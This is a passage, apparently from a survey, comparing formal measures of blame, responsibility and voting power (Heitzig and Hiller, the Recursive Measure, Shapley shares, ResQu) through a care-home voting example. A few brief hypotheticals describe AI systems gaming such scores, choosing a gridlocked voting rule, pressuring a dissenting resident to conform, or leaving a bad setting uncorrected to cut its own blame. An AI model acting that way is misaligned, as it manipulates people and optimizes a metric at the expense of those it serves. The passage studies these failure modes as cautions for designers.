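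| Requirement | 0: strict causation | 1: guarantee | 2: worst case | 3: risk | 4: negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voids: without outside uncertainty, some group bears blame for any avoidable harm | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| No unavoidable blame: every group has a plan sure to keep it free of blame | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Full blame for a reckless act that happened to do no harm | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
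| Full blame for an act that was necessary but not sufficient for the harm | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A larger group never has less responsibility than a group inside it | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Responsibility beforehand never exceeds the possible blame afterwards | – | yes | yes | no | yes |
| More ambiguity never lowers responsibility beforehand | – | no | no | yes | no |
| Full responsibility beforehand if acting would help but the agent fears it won't | – | yes | no | yes | yes |
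| Full responsibility beforehand if acting can't help but the agent can't know that | – | no | no | yes | yes |
| Two successive decisions by one agent count as a single decision | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The timing of an uncertain event doesn't matter if the agent can't observe it | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

No variant meets every requirement. The guarantee score avoids both voids and unavoidable blame, but it assigns no blame to someone who fires a gun at a prisoner without knowing whether it is loaded, if the gun turns out to be empty. Only two scores assign blame in this case and also meet the requirements about fear and ignorance, but the risk score makes some blame unavoidable and the negligence score leaves voids.

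In a majority vote between a harmful and a harmless option, every score is either 0 or 1. Suppose an odd number N of people vote, and u of the m people in a group vote for the harmful option. The guarantee score is 1 if u > N/2. The worst-case score is 1 if u > m − N/2 > 0. The risk and negligence scores are both 1 if u > m − N/2 and u > 0.

In the 11–0 vote, each resident has a risk score and a negligence score of 1, because each risked casting the deciding vote. The guarantee and worst-case scores are 0 for any single resident but 1 for any six together. A group's score does not depend on how the others actually voted, or on opinion polls, since Heitzig and Hiller hold that even a predicted landslide does not reduce anyone's responsibility to vote against the harm.

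A group can also have less blame than its individual members. Suppose that in a group of eight residents, two vote to end the visits and six vote to keep them. The six guarantee that the visits continue, so the group scores 0, but each of the two who voted to end them still has a negligence score of 1.

If the home instead draws one ballot at random and follows it, a group of m voters controls exactly m/N of the probability. Its forward score is m/N under the first three variants, and its blame is u/N if u members vote for the harmful option. Variant 4 gives the same numbers, because a vote for a harmless option carries no risk of its own. In the home's committee of eleven, each resident has a forward score of 1/11, compared with a forward risk score of 1 under majority rule. The majority-rule score is 1 because the risk score is the maximum across scenarios, and a resident's vote decides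 the outcome in some scenarios, even though it changes nothing in the others. Under the random draw, a resident controls 1/11 of the probability in every scenario.

### Unavoidable blame on the odd-even committee

Heitzig and Hiller's formulas can be applied to the odd-even rule, although they do not score it themselves. Suppose the undesired outcome is a refusal to extend the visiting hours, and consider any group of one or two voters. However the group votes, there is a scenario for the remaining votes in which the hours are not extended but would have been if the group had voted differently. The shortfall in that scenario is 1 − 0 = 1, so every option has a risk of 1.

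Each voter's risk score is thus 1 whatever they do, even if the committee extends the hours. The minimum risk is also 1, so the negligence score is 1 − 1 = 0 for every voter and every pair. The committee as a whole has no other votes to be uncertain about and could have made sure the hours were extended, so its negligence score is 1 if they stay as they are. By this measure, only the committee as a whole is to blame, and the choice did lie with the whole committee.

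That last step depends on treating a voting group as one agent who fills in all its ballots, as Heitzig and Hiller do for elections. Hiller and colleagues score each member's decision separately, and one of their examples is in effect an odd-even rule for two. Two self-driving cars approach each other on a narrow road and avoid a crash only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. Each car has a risk score of 1 and a negligence score of 0 whichever way it moves. The pair scores 0 on both measures, so even the two together are not to blame for a crash. If the three residents vote in separate booths and can't coordinate, scoring their decisions separately probably fits them better, and nobody would then be to blame for a refusal.

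Hiller and colleagues use the same game to prove that three plausible requirements conflict. First, an agent should get the same score for the same action in situations it can't tell apart. Second, an agent should score 0 if its action ensures a good outcome and any other action would have ensured a bad one. Third, an agent should score 1 if its action ensures a bad outcome and any other action would have ensured a good one. Suppose the second car can't see which way the first has gone. By the second and third requirements, moving right should score 0 if the first car has gone right and 1 if it has gone left. But the second car can't tell these situations apart, so by the first requirement its score has to be the same in both.

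An auditor could therefore read the risk and negligence scores together as a warning sign. A high unavoidable risk and a negligence score of 0 mean that a person may be pivotal but has no way to tell which choice is better. The same pattern also appears in ordinary elections with three or more options. Under plurality voting, a small group can't know which of the harmless options has the best chance of beating the harmful one. Heitzig and Hiller show that the group then has full blame under variant 3 and none under variant 4, however it votes. Letting people approve several options removes the problem, since they can approve everything except the harmful one.

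### Partial efficacy and the Recursive Measure

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh objects that pivotality gives no credit for a unanimous vote, and he wants to count such contributions as power. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, he compares the voters to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither shot made the difference, but both contributed to the death. He calls such an outcome "overdetermined, not non-determined".

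Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, therefore replace the probability of being pivotal with a voter's expected efficacy, which can be partial. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, set out the definition compactly. Take a vote profile and let one person on the winning side switch. If the outcome stays the same, the new profile is a *loyal child* of the old one. A voter's efficacy in a profile is

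- 1 if the voter is pivotal,
- 0 if the voter is on the losing side,
- otherwise the average of the voter's efficacy in the loyal children.

The *Recursive Measure* is the average efficacy over all profiles, weighted by their probabilities.

In a 3–0 majority vote, nobody is pivotal. The vote has three loyal children, one for each voter who might switch. A is pivotal in the two where B or C switches and on the losing side in the one where A switches, so A's efficacy is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

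When w people vote for the winning side and q votes are needed, the same steps give q/w for each winner. At 11–0 this is 6/11, or about 0.55, compared with a degree of responsibility of 1/6. Suppose winners switch sides one by one in random order until only six remain, so that each of the six is pivotal. The chance that a particular resident is among them is 6/11. Abizadeh and Vetta interpret the measure using a random walk of this kind.

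The Recursive Measure also gives different scores to unequal contributions that have the same degree of responsibility. In one of Abizadeh's examples, a proposal needs the votes of party 1 and at least one of parties 2 and 3, and all three vote no. No party is pivotal. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other party would have to switch before its own vote could change the outcome. The Recursive Measure gives 2/3 to party 1 and 1/3 to each of the others, because party 1 becomes pivotal if either of the others switches, while parties 2 and 3 become pivotal only if party 1 switches.

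Abizadeh and Vetta judge measures of power by whether they satisfy *postulates*, conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. Voters who are never pivotal must have no power. A bloc of voters must be at least as powerful as its strongest member was alone. Two voters must not gain power by quarrelling, so that their votes no longer work together even when they agree. The Recursive Measure satisfies all of these and five postulates about voters with a veto. Of those five, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley-Shubik index fails two.

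Two of the veto postulates limit the power of a bloc that includes a voter with a veto. Under unanimity with three voters, each has a pivotality of 1/4, for a total of 3/4. If they form a single bloc, it decides everything and scores 1. This gain is strange because forming the bloc removes options without adding any. Under the Recursive Measure, each voter scores 5/12 before they join, and their total of 5/4 is higher than the bloc's score of 1.

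These proofs apply only to monotone rules under which both outcomes are possible. Under the odd-even rule, which isn't monotone, the definition contradicts itself. When A and B vote yes and C votes no, the outcome is no. A is pivotal and should therefore score 1, but A is also on the losing side and should therefore score 0. This conflict can't arise under a monotone rule, because a pivotal voter is then always on the winning side.

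Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) briefly discuss such votes in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*. They regard being pivotal against the outcome as consistent with having power, because a voter can vote strategically against the result they prefer. On the odd-even committee, only someone who has seen the other slips can do this, so extending the measure to include such votes would again give the degenerate structure the maximum score.

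### Scores for the five test rules

The table assumes that each vote is a fair coin flip. The average degree of responsibility counts a voter's responsibility for whichever outcome occurs. The last two columns give the highest score any vote could bring, whichever outcome is harmful.

| Rule and voter | Average degree of responsibility | Recursive Measure | Highest risk score | Highest negligence score |
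|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides: A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A decides: B or C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority: each voter | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanimity: each voter | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd-even: each voter | 1 | not defined | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed outcome: each voter | 0 | not defined | 0 | 0 |

An AI system that maximized either the total degree of responsibility or total pivotality would choose the odd-even rule. If it maximized the total Recursive Measure, it would have to choose from the eighteen monotone rules for three voters that allow both outcomes. Majority rule has the highest total among them, 2. Using the negligence score would avoid the odd-even rule, but the score doesn't distinguish majority rule from unanimity.

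### Blame afterwards and power beforehand

A good measure of blame ignores some of the facts that matter most for power. Heitzig and Hiller leave out how likely other people are to vote each way, because a voter could otherwise excuse a harmful vote by saying that the result was certain anyway. Anyone with a vote in a two-option majority election therefore has a forward risk score of 1, whether there are three voters or a hundred million. That may fairly describe a citizen's duty, but an AI system that relied on this score could enlarge the care home's committee from three members to three thousand without detecting any change in the score, although each resident's chance of deciding anything would almost vanish.

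The Recursive Measure uses probabilities, but its scores barely fall as an electorate grows. Under majority rule with n voters, the winners' efficacies always add up to the number of votes needed, (n + 1)/2, so when every voter is in the same position, each voter's score is (n + 1)/(2n). With a million voters this is just above one half, while the coin-flip probability of being pivotal is about 0.0008. The score is close to one half because voters are on the winning side about half the time and get substantial credit whenever they are.

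Abizadeh would reply that this comparison assumes what he denies, that people exercise power only when they could have changed the outcome alone. His best evidence is the case of permanent minorities. Suppose seven of the eleven residents always vote together against the other four. Nobody is ever pivotal, so pivotality gives all eleven a score of 0 and doesn't distinguish the seven from the four. The Recursive Measure gives each of the seven 6/7 and each of the four 0. It also gives 0 to a spectator who merely copies the voters, unlike the prediction value of Koster and colleagues. It is clearly the better indicator here of whose votes produce the home's decisions.

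It is less suitable for measuring what a resident can achieve. Suppose ten residents always vote to end evening visits and one wants to keep them. She can't change the result, yet her efficacy rises from 0 to 6/11 if she votes with the others instead of against them. An AI system told to raise the lowest score in the home could do so by persuading her to give in.

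## Splitting one outcome into shares with the Shapley value

Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give away. If both give to a project that needs the full $2,000, it goes ahead and does 15 units of good. Without Alice's money there would be no project, so by the but-for test she can claim all 15 units. Bob can too, so their claims total 30 units, twice the good the project does. The test can also assign too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have got calculus from the other, so by this test neither earns any credit.

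Nuño Sempere's 2019 essay *Shapley values* uses both cases to argue for a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Under this rule, Alice and Bob each get credit for 7.5 units, and Newton and Leibniz each get credit for half of calculus. Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley shares always add up to the whole result, so they count each result exactly once.

### Averaging over arrival orders

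Suppose the members of a group arrive one at a time, in random order, and each newcomer gets credit for the difference their arrival makes. A member's *Shapley value* is their average credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is what the members of a set S achieve without the others, member i's value in a group of n is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Of Alice and Bob, whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 15, so each averages 7.5.

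*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how teams of AI agents behave, lists the four standard axioms behind the formula:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to what the whole group achieves.
- *Symmetry*: members who contribute equally get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a member who never adds anything gets 0.
- *Additivity*: if a result is the sum of two results, each member's share is the sum of their two shares.

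Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed using it for yes-or-no voting, where it is called the *Shapley-Shubik index*. They wrote that any other way of assigning power in a committee leads to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover say this is false, because the proof covers cooperative games in general and breaks down for voting rules, which can't be added together. Pradeep Dubey gave a correct proof in 1975, but it needs a different fourth axiom, which Felsenthal and Machover don't find compelling for a measure of voting power.

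### Three voters in six orders

Scoring a voting rule starts with everyone voting no. The voters then switch to yes one by one, and a voter gets +1 if their switch turns the outcome into a yes and −1 if it turns the outcome back into a no.

| Order | A decides | Majority | Unanimity | Odd-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A +1 | B +1 | C +1 | A +1, B −1, C +1 |
| A, C, B | A +1 | C +1 | B +1 | A +1, C −1, B +1 |
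| B, A, C | A +1 | A +1 | C +1 | B +1, A −1, C +1 |
| B, C, A | A +1 | C +1 | A +1 | B +1, C −1, A +1 |
| C, A, B | A +1 | A +1 | B +1 | C +1, A −1, B +1 |
| C, B, A | A +1 | B +1 | A +1 | C +1, B −1, A +1 |

Under majority rule, the second voter to arrive always makes the proposal pass, and under unanimity the third does. Each voter arrives second in two of the six orders and third in two, so each voter's share is 2/6 under either rule. Under the odd-even rule, A gets +1 in four orders and −1 in two, so A's share is (4 − 2)/6, which is also 2/6. Under the fixed outcome, the result is yes before anyone arrives, so nobody gets credit.

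| Rule | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | How much A's yes raises the chance of a yes (fair-coin votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Odd-even | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Fixed outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle three rules had to get the same scores because symmetry requires equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to 1 whenever three yes votes produce a yes and three no votes produce a no. The index can therefore show that one voter has more influence than another, but not that all of them have very little. An AI system told to equalize the residents' shares would have no reason to prefer majority rule to gridlock, or to a committee in which nobody can steer the outcome.

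With four voters, the odd-even rule gives contributions of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Each voter is equally likely to hold each place, so everyone gets 0. If a fifth voter joins, everyone gets 1/5. In a home with thirty residents, each would get 0, and if one moved out, the others would each get 1/29, although none of them could steer the outcome any better than before. Dropping the minus signs doesn't help, because every arrival would then count as +1 and every voter would get 1, which is their pivotality.

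Napel notes that the index also results from a model in which all voters say yes with the same unknown probability p, and every value of p is equally likely. This model explains the 1/3. Under the odd-even rule with two other voters, A's yes raises the chance of a yes outcome by (1 − 2p)², which averages 1/3. The two other voters agree two times out of three on average, so A's yes will usually make the total odd. With three other voters the effect is (1 − 2p)³, which is positive when p is below one half, negative when it is above, and zero on average. Felsenthal and Machover accept that the index measures influence when derived this way, but add that it no longer depends on the rules alone, because it assumes that voters behave like clones.

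### Influence over a decision or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover think much of the confusion about voting power comes from giving one name to two ideas. *I-power* is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. *P-power* is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Penrose measured I-power, and Shapley and Shubik measured P-power. Shapley was explicit about the prize, writing that "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

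Treating the outcome as a prize to divide makes sense when parties form a government and share out the ministries. It fits a vote on visiting hours much less well, since longer hours benefit or annoy every resident, including those who voted the other way. Coleman made this objection in 1971, arguing that a committee usually decides whether to act, and that the action has its own consequences, which the winners can't split as they like. Dividing a prize also requires bargaining and binding promises, and such promises are hard to enforce when the ballot is secret.

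Felsenthal and Machover show how the confusion affected later work. In 1977 the geographer R. J. Johnston applied a version of Banzhaf's index to the European Community. The political scientist Michael Laver objected that the index gave a full point to each of two parties that could bring down a winning coalition, when they should share the profits. A full point is correct for I-power, because either party could have changed the outcome. Johnston compromised with a new index that divides one point among all the parties able to bring the coalition down. In Felsenthal and Machover's view, the new index has no coherent justification as a measure of either I-power or shares in the profits.

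Napel interprets the Shapley-Shubik index without assuming that voters are dividing a prize. Suppose residents of a home vote on a closing time, each resident's ideal time is drawn independently from the same distribution, and majority voting selects the middle ideal time. A resident's index is then the probability that the home picks exactly the time they wanted. This is a narrow form of influence because it ignores how close the chosen time is to what the other residents wanted.

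### Sharing out the blame for a team's failure

Shapley shares suit blame better, because a group's failure has a definite size that somebody may need to divide. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) begins with a hundred fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. None of them could have expected to make a difference, so their individual blame is close to zero, yet the group is clearly to blame.

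Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score groups first. For each alternative open to a group, they take the amount by which it would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome and discount it for the cost of coordinating. The group's blame is the highest of these figures. They then use the Shapley formula to divide the blame of everyone together into individual shares. They justify this choice with Peyton Young's 1985 proof that no other division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and *strong monotonicity*. Strong monotonicity means that somebody who adds more to every group's blame never gets a smaller share.

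In the main example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that each member who applied social pressure would raise everyone's chance by 5 points at a cost of 100. Changing her own vote would have cost her a further 2,000. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would have been 0.120. If she had thought social pressure less effective, at 3 points per member, the group's blame would have fallen to 0.317, but her share would have risen slightly, to 0.079, because her vote would have mattered more.

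No share can be negative here, because a larger group can always do whatever a smaller group inside it could. Contributions therefore can't cancel out under the odd-even rule, but the shares still don't show the rule's fault. With fair-coin votes and no costs, the whole committee could have lowered the probability of a refusal from one half to zero, so each of three residents gets 1/6 under both the odd-even rule and majority rule. The group scores used to calculate the shares are more informative, because they show that a single resident could have lowered that probability by 1/4 under majority rule but not at all under the odd-even rule. An auditor should ask for these scores as well as the shares.

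Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams that make a series of decisions. The loss to divide is the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it can expect from its actual behaviour. They compare five methods:

- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have put right.
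- *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have put right alone.
- The *Shapley value* and the *Banzhaf index* average what an agent adds to the other groups' ability to put things right. The Banzhaf index gives every group equal weight.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, takes the loss each group could have avoided, splits it equally among the members who make a difference to any group, and averages over groups.

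| Requirement | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the loss | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Total blame equals the loss | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| No group gets more blame than it could have avoided | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Equal contributors get equal blame | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
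| An agent that makes no difference gets none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blame depends only on what an agent adds to each group, and never falls as that rises | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Performing better never brings more blame | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |

They prove that no method can meet the second, fourth, fifth and last requirements together. The Shapley value fails the last one, which matters most for an AI system that learns from its score. Suppose a resident sets the heating and software can override the setting. A good setting without an override is worth 10, a bad one is worth 7, and an override is always worth 8. If the resident chooses a bad setting and the software does nothing, the loss is 3, and the Shapley formula assigns 2.5 of the blame to the resident and 0.5 to the software. If the software overrides the bad setting, the loss falls to 2, but each is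 assigned 1, because neither could have reached 10 alone. Overriding therefore raises the software's blame from 0.5 to 1, so software trained to minimize its blame would leave the bad setting in place.

Their first experiment has a similar structure. One agent steers a figure across a grid, and a second can override its moves but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent decides when to override using an estimate of how often the first chooses well. It performs best when this estimate is correct, so that is when its blame should be lowest. This held under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

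In the second experiment, at least m of four agents had to change course for the team to succeed, and none did. With m = 1, each agent could have fixed the problem alone, so their marginal contributions add up to four times the actual loss. With m = 2, their marginal contributions add up to zero, while their Banzhaf indices add up to one and a half times the loss. The Shapley value gives each agent a quarter of the loss whatever the value of m.

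Later work extends the approach to chance events and to chains of decisions. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If it had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. The crash would have been prevented if either car had stopped. Braking by both would therefore have cut the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.12, and the cars share responsibility for the difference of 0.88. The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, so the car with the better chance of stopping bears more of the responsibility.

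These figures depend on what the calculation assumes about absent members. Mu and Najib assume that absent members do everything possible to prevent the harm. If the calculation instead assumed that absent drivers also never braked, a crash would be certain in every comparison and both shares would be 0. *MACIE* has absent agents follow a baseline policy, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces absent actions with a safe baseline. Two audits of the same accident can therefore produce different shares even if the arithmetic in both is correct.

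*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) traces how a single decision affects an outcome. In a simulated case of sepsis, treatment failed after a clinician followed an AI's recommendation. Overriding the recommendation at one step would have given an 82 per cent chance of success. About 46 per cent of that effect would have come through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the Shapley formula divides this part between them. The rest would have come through changes in the patient's condition.

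Developers also use such shares as training signals for teams of language models. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), agents that make the team worse get negative shares. Calculating exact shares requires the result of every possible sub-team, so *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) removes one agent at a time and measures the change in the team's reward. This takes much less computation, but it applies the but-for test again. Like Newton and Leibniz, two agents that could each have done the job alone would both get nothing.

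### Drawing one person's choice at random

Suppose the three residents put their votes in a hat, draw one and follow it. Each resident's Shapley share is 1/3, as under majority rule, but here it is also that resident's chance of deciding the outcome, as it was in Heitzig and Hiller's scores for a random ballot.

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine this procedure, called a *random dictatorship*, as a way to settle disagreements about how an AI model should behave. They define impact for a model and not for a person. The model repeatedly chooses between two options. Let α be a list of the differences between the options' features, θ the weights the model puts on those features, and σ(α·θ) its probability of choosing the first option. The model's impact is

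ψ(θ) = E[α (σ(α·θ) − ½)],

the average mix of features its choices deliver, compared with tossing a coin. A person whose own weights are θₙ gets a benefit of θₙ·ψ.

Wojtowicz and colleagues define a person's effect on others as a *participation externality*. They compare the model trained on everyone's data with one trained without person n to find how much better or worse off each other person is. This is a but-for measure too. If everybody had identical preferences, removing one person would change nothing, so each would score 0 even though the model did exactly what they all wanted.

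Under a random dictatorship, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and if everybody agrees, the model does what they want. The main theorem shows that a single fixed model can replace the lottery. If A and B prefer the first of two options and C prefers the second, a model that picks the first option two times out of three gives everyone the same expected benefit as drawing a resident at random. In general, one set of weights can exactly match the lottery's expected benefit for every person if the lottery's average impact lies strictly inside the range that models can achieve. At the edge of that range, a model can only get arbitrarily close.

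Standard training on human feedback already comes close to this in one special case, when people label without random error, each person's share of the labels is the same on every question, and the training questions match those the model is given in use. Someone who supplied 2 per cent of the labels then has, in effect, a 2 per cent chance of deciding. If the labels are noisy, this no longer holds, and people can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

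Equal chances of deciding can still produce poor decisions. Suppose ten residents each get a benefit of 1 from quiet evenings, and an eleventh gets 11 from evening visits because her family can't come at any other time. Allowing visits gives the higher total benefit, but if a randomly drawn resident decides, visits are allowed only one time in eleven, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method, called random dictatorship, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. The loss was moderate in their four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. However, some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers would have been worse off than with a model that chose at random. All these results assume that a person's benefit is a weighted sum of the options' features.

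### Credit for the past and choices about the future

Sempere also recommends Shapley shares as a guide to action. Suppose twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work alone and each produce 10. Under the but-for test, each person gets credit for the full 100 by joining, so they all join, even though working alone would have produced 200 in total. Each person's Shapley share is 5 for joining and 10 for working alone, so choosing the larger share leads to the better outcome.

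But maximizing one's own share can also waste effort. Suppose calculus is worth 100, Newton is already working on it, and Leibniz could do something else worth 40. If Leibniz duplicates Newton's work, he gets a share of 50 and the world gets 100. If he does the other work, he gets a share of 40 and the world gets 140. Under the but-for test, he would get no credit for the duplication, so maximizing his credit would lead him to the better choice. Shapley shares are therefore better suited to dividing credit for a finished result than to choosing what to do next.

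Even for a finished result, the shares depend on who counts as a separate agent. In one of Sempere's examples, a state vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one agent, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies. Similarly, a resident who plans their care with one indispensable piece of software gets half the credit for the plan, but only 1/11 if the software counts as ten indispensable modules, even though the resident can do exactly as much as before.

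## A person deciding with the help of an automated alarm

Dividing a piece of software into ten modules makes no difference to a measure that puts everything automated on one side and counts whatever is left as the person's. Two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, designed it for an arrangement common in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. A machine classifies an event, a person sees its verdict along with other evidence, and the person then decides what to do. The human share is

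H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the final action, Y is everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended, and H is entropy. The numerator, the average uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known, has the same form as Diskin and Koppel's "control", with the machine in place of the other voters. The share is 0 if the machine's output settles the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

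Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility. They found Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k+1) of limited use for designing systems, because it describes one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over events that haven't happened yet.

### A weak alarm and an accurate one

Suppose a factory worker inspects items, 40 per cent of which are defective. Defective items tend to be longer, but the lengths overlap, so the worker alone would be right 69 per cent of the time. An alarm that relies on different evidence also checks each item. The worker then accepts or rejects the item and can overrule the alarm. A correct decision earns one point, rejecting an intact item loses one, and accepting a defective item loses two.

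A weak alarm flags 69 per cent of the defective items and 31 per cent of the intact ones. The probability that an item is defective is then 0.60 if the alarm sounds and 0.23 if it stays silent. In either case, the item's length can easily outweigh the alarm. An accurate alarm flags 87 per cent of the defective items and 13 per cent of the intact ones, so the probabilities become 0.82 and 0.09, and only an extreme length outweighs the alarm. The table assumes that the worker combines the alarm and the item's length in the way that earns the most points on average.

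| | Weak alarm | Accurate alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Worker rejects the item after an alarm | 79% | 98% |
| Worker rejects the item without an alarm | 16% | 1% |
| Decisions that go against the alarm | 18% | 1.6% |
| Uncertainty about the decision (bits) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Uncertainty left once the alarm is known (bits) | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Human share | 69% | 12% |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 88% |

The worker has the same authority in both columns, but with the accurate alarm, the worker has good reason to use that authority on only about one item in sixty. A worker who uses it perfectly makes about three more correct decisions per thousand than the alarm would alone. Unlike the AIs whose enfranchisement Moon and Boudreaux describe, the alarm has no vote, but it largely determines the result.

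Douer and Meyer's own example is a weapon system in which a human operator makes the final decision on every target. They measure the ability to tell targets from other objects by *sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds. The factory worker and the weak alarm each have a sensitivity of 1, and the accurate alarm has 2.3. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the human share drops below 20 per cent, and at triple it is close to zero. Ignoring reaction time, the share is the same whether the system waits for approval or fires unless the operator aborts, because the operator makes the same decision with the same information.

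### What people did with the alarms

The factory figures are the settings from an experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019). Sixty students judged rectangles of different heights on a screen, with a red or green square as the alarm. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (a sensitivity of 1), and the rest saw easier ones (2.3). Everyone made 100 decisions with each alarm, and only the last 50 counted. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how far they had relied on themselves rather than on the alarm.

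A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard rectangles and two alarms, each with a sensitivity of 2.3. One was the accurate alarm from before. The other was overcautious, flagging 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also 65 per cent of the intact ones. The model predicts that even a poor judge should rely much less on an alarm whose threshold reflects priorities different from their own.

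| Experiment and rectangles | Alarm | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, hard | weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| First, hard | accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First, easy | weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First, easy | accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second, hard | accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second, hard | overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, the measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted shares and 0.94 with the self-ratings. The participants therefore had a fairly good sense of when they mattered, but their self-ratings depended more on how good they thought the alarm was than on how much they had contributed. Most participants were engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, so the close match may not hold in a hospital.

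The large exception is the students who had hard rectangles and an accurate alarm. In both experiments their share was more than three times the prediction. They overestimated their own eyesight, and their additional share consisted largely of mistakes. Together with the alarm they reached a sensitivity of only 2.0, so they would have done better to always follow the alarm.

Observers judge a user's responsibility less well than the user does. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, paired people who used an alarm with people who watched them. The users tended to blame the system for bad outcomes, while the observers took too little account of what the system could do.

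Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a similar disagreement in an Israeli dairy. A sensor signals when a milk container is empty, and the operator then starts a cleaning cycle, which ruins any milk still inside. About one alert in four thousand is false. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty 99.8 per cent of the time. Climbing up to check the container costs 750 shekels in lost production, while the expected loss from cleaning without checking is about 11 shekels. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, which gives the operator a share of zero. The researchers described to staff an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator assigned that person little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor, two managers and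 a production worker all held the operator responsible.

The researchers acknowledge that five respondents provide only anecdotal evidence. The supervisor also had a point, because the operator could have called the colleague who had filled that container half an hour earlier. A call that cost less than about 11 shekels would have been worth making whenever the operator had doubts. The score of zero is correct only if the operator's sole options are to obey the alarm or climb the ladder.

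### Full marks for tossing a coin

If the worker ignores the accurate alarm and tosses a coin for each item, the alarm's output doesn't help predict the decision. H(Z|Y) and H(Z) are therefore both 1 bit, and the human share is 100 per cent. The next table compares this with other ways of using the same alarm.

| Worker's behaviour with the accurate alarm | Decisions against the alarm | Human share | Correct decisions |
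|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys it | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Combines it with the item's length as well as possible | 1.6% | 12% | 87.8% |
| Obeys it, but reverses one decision in ten at random | 10% | 47% | 80% |
| Never looks at it, but is just as accurate | 22% | 77% | 87.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

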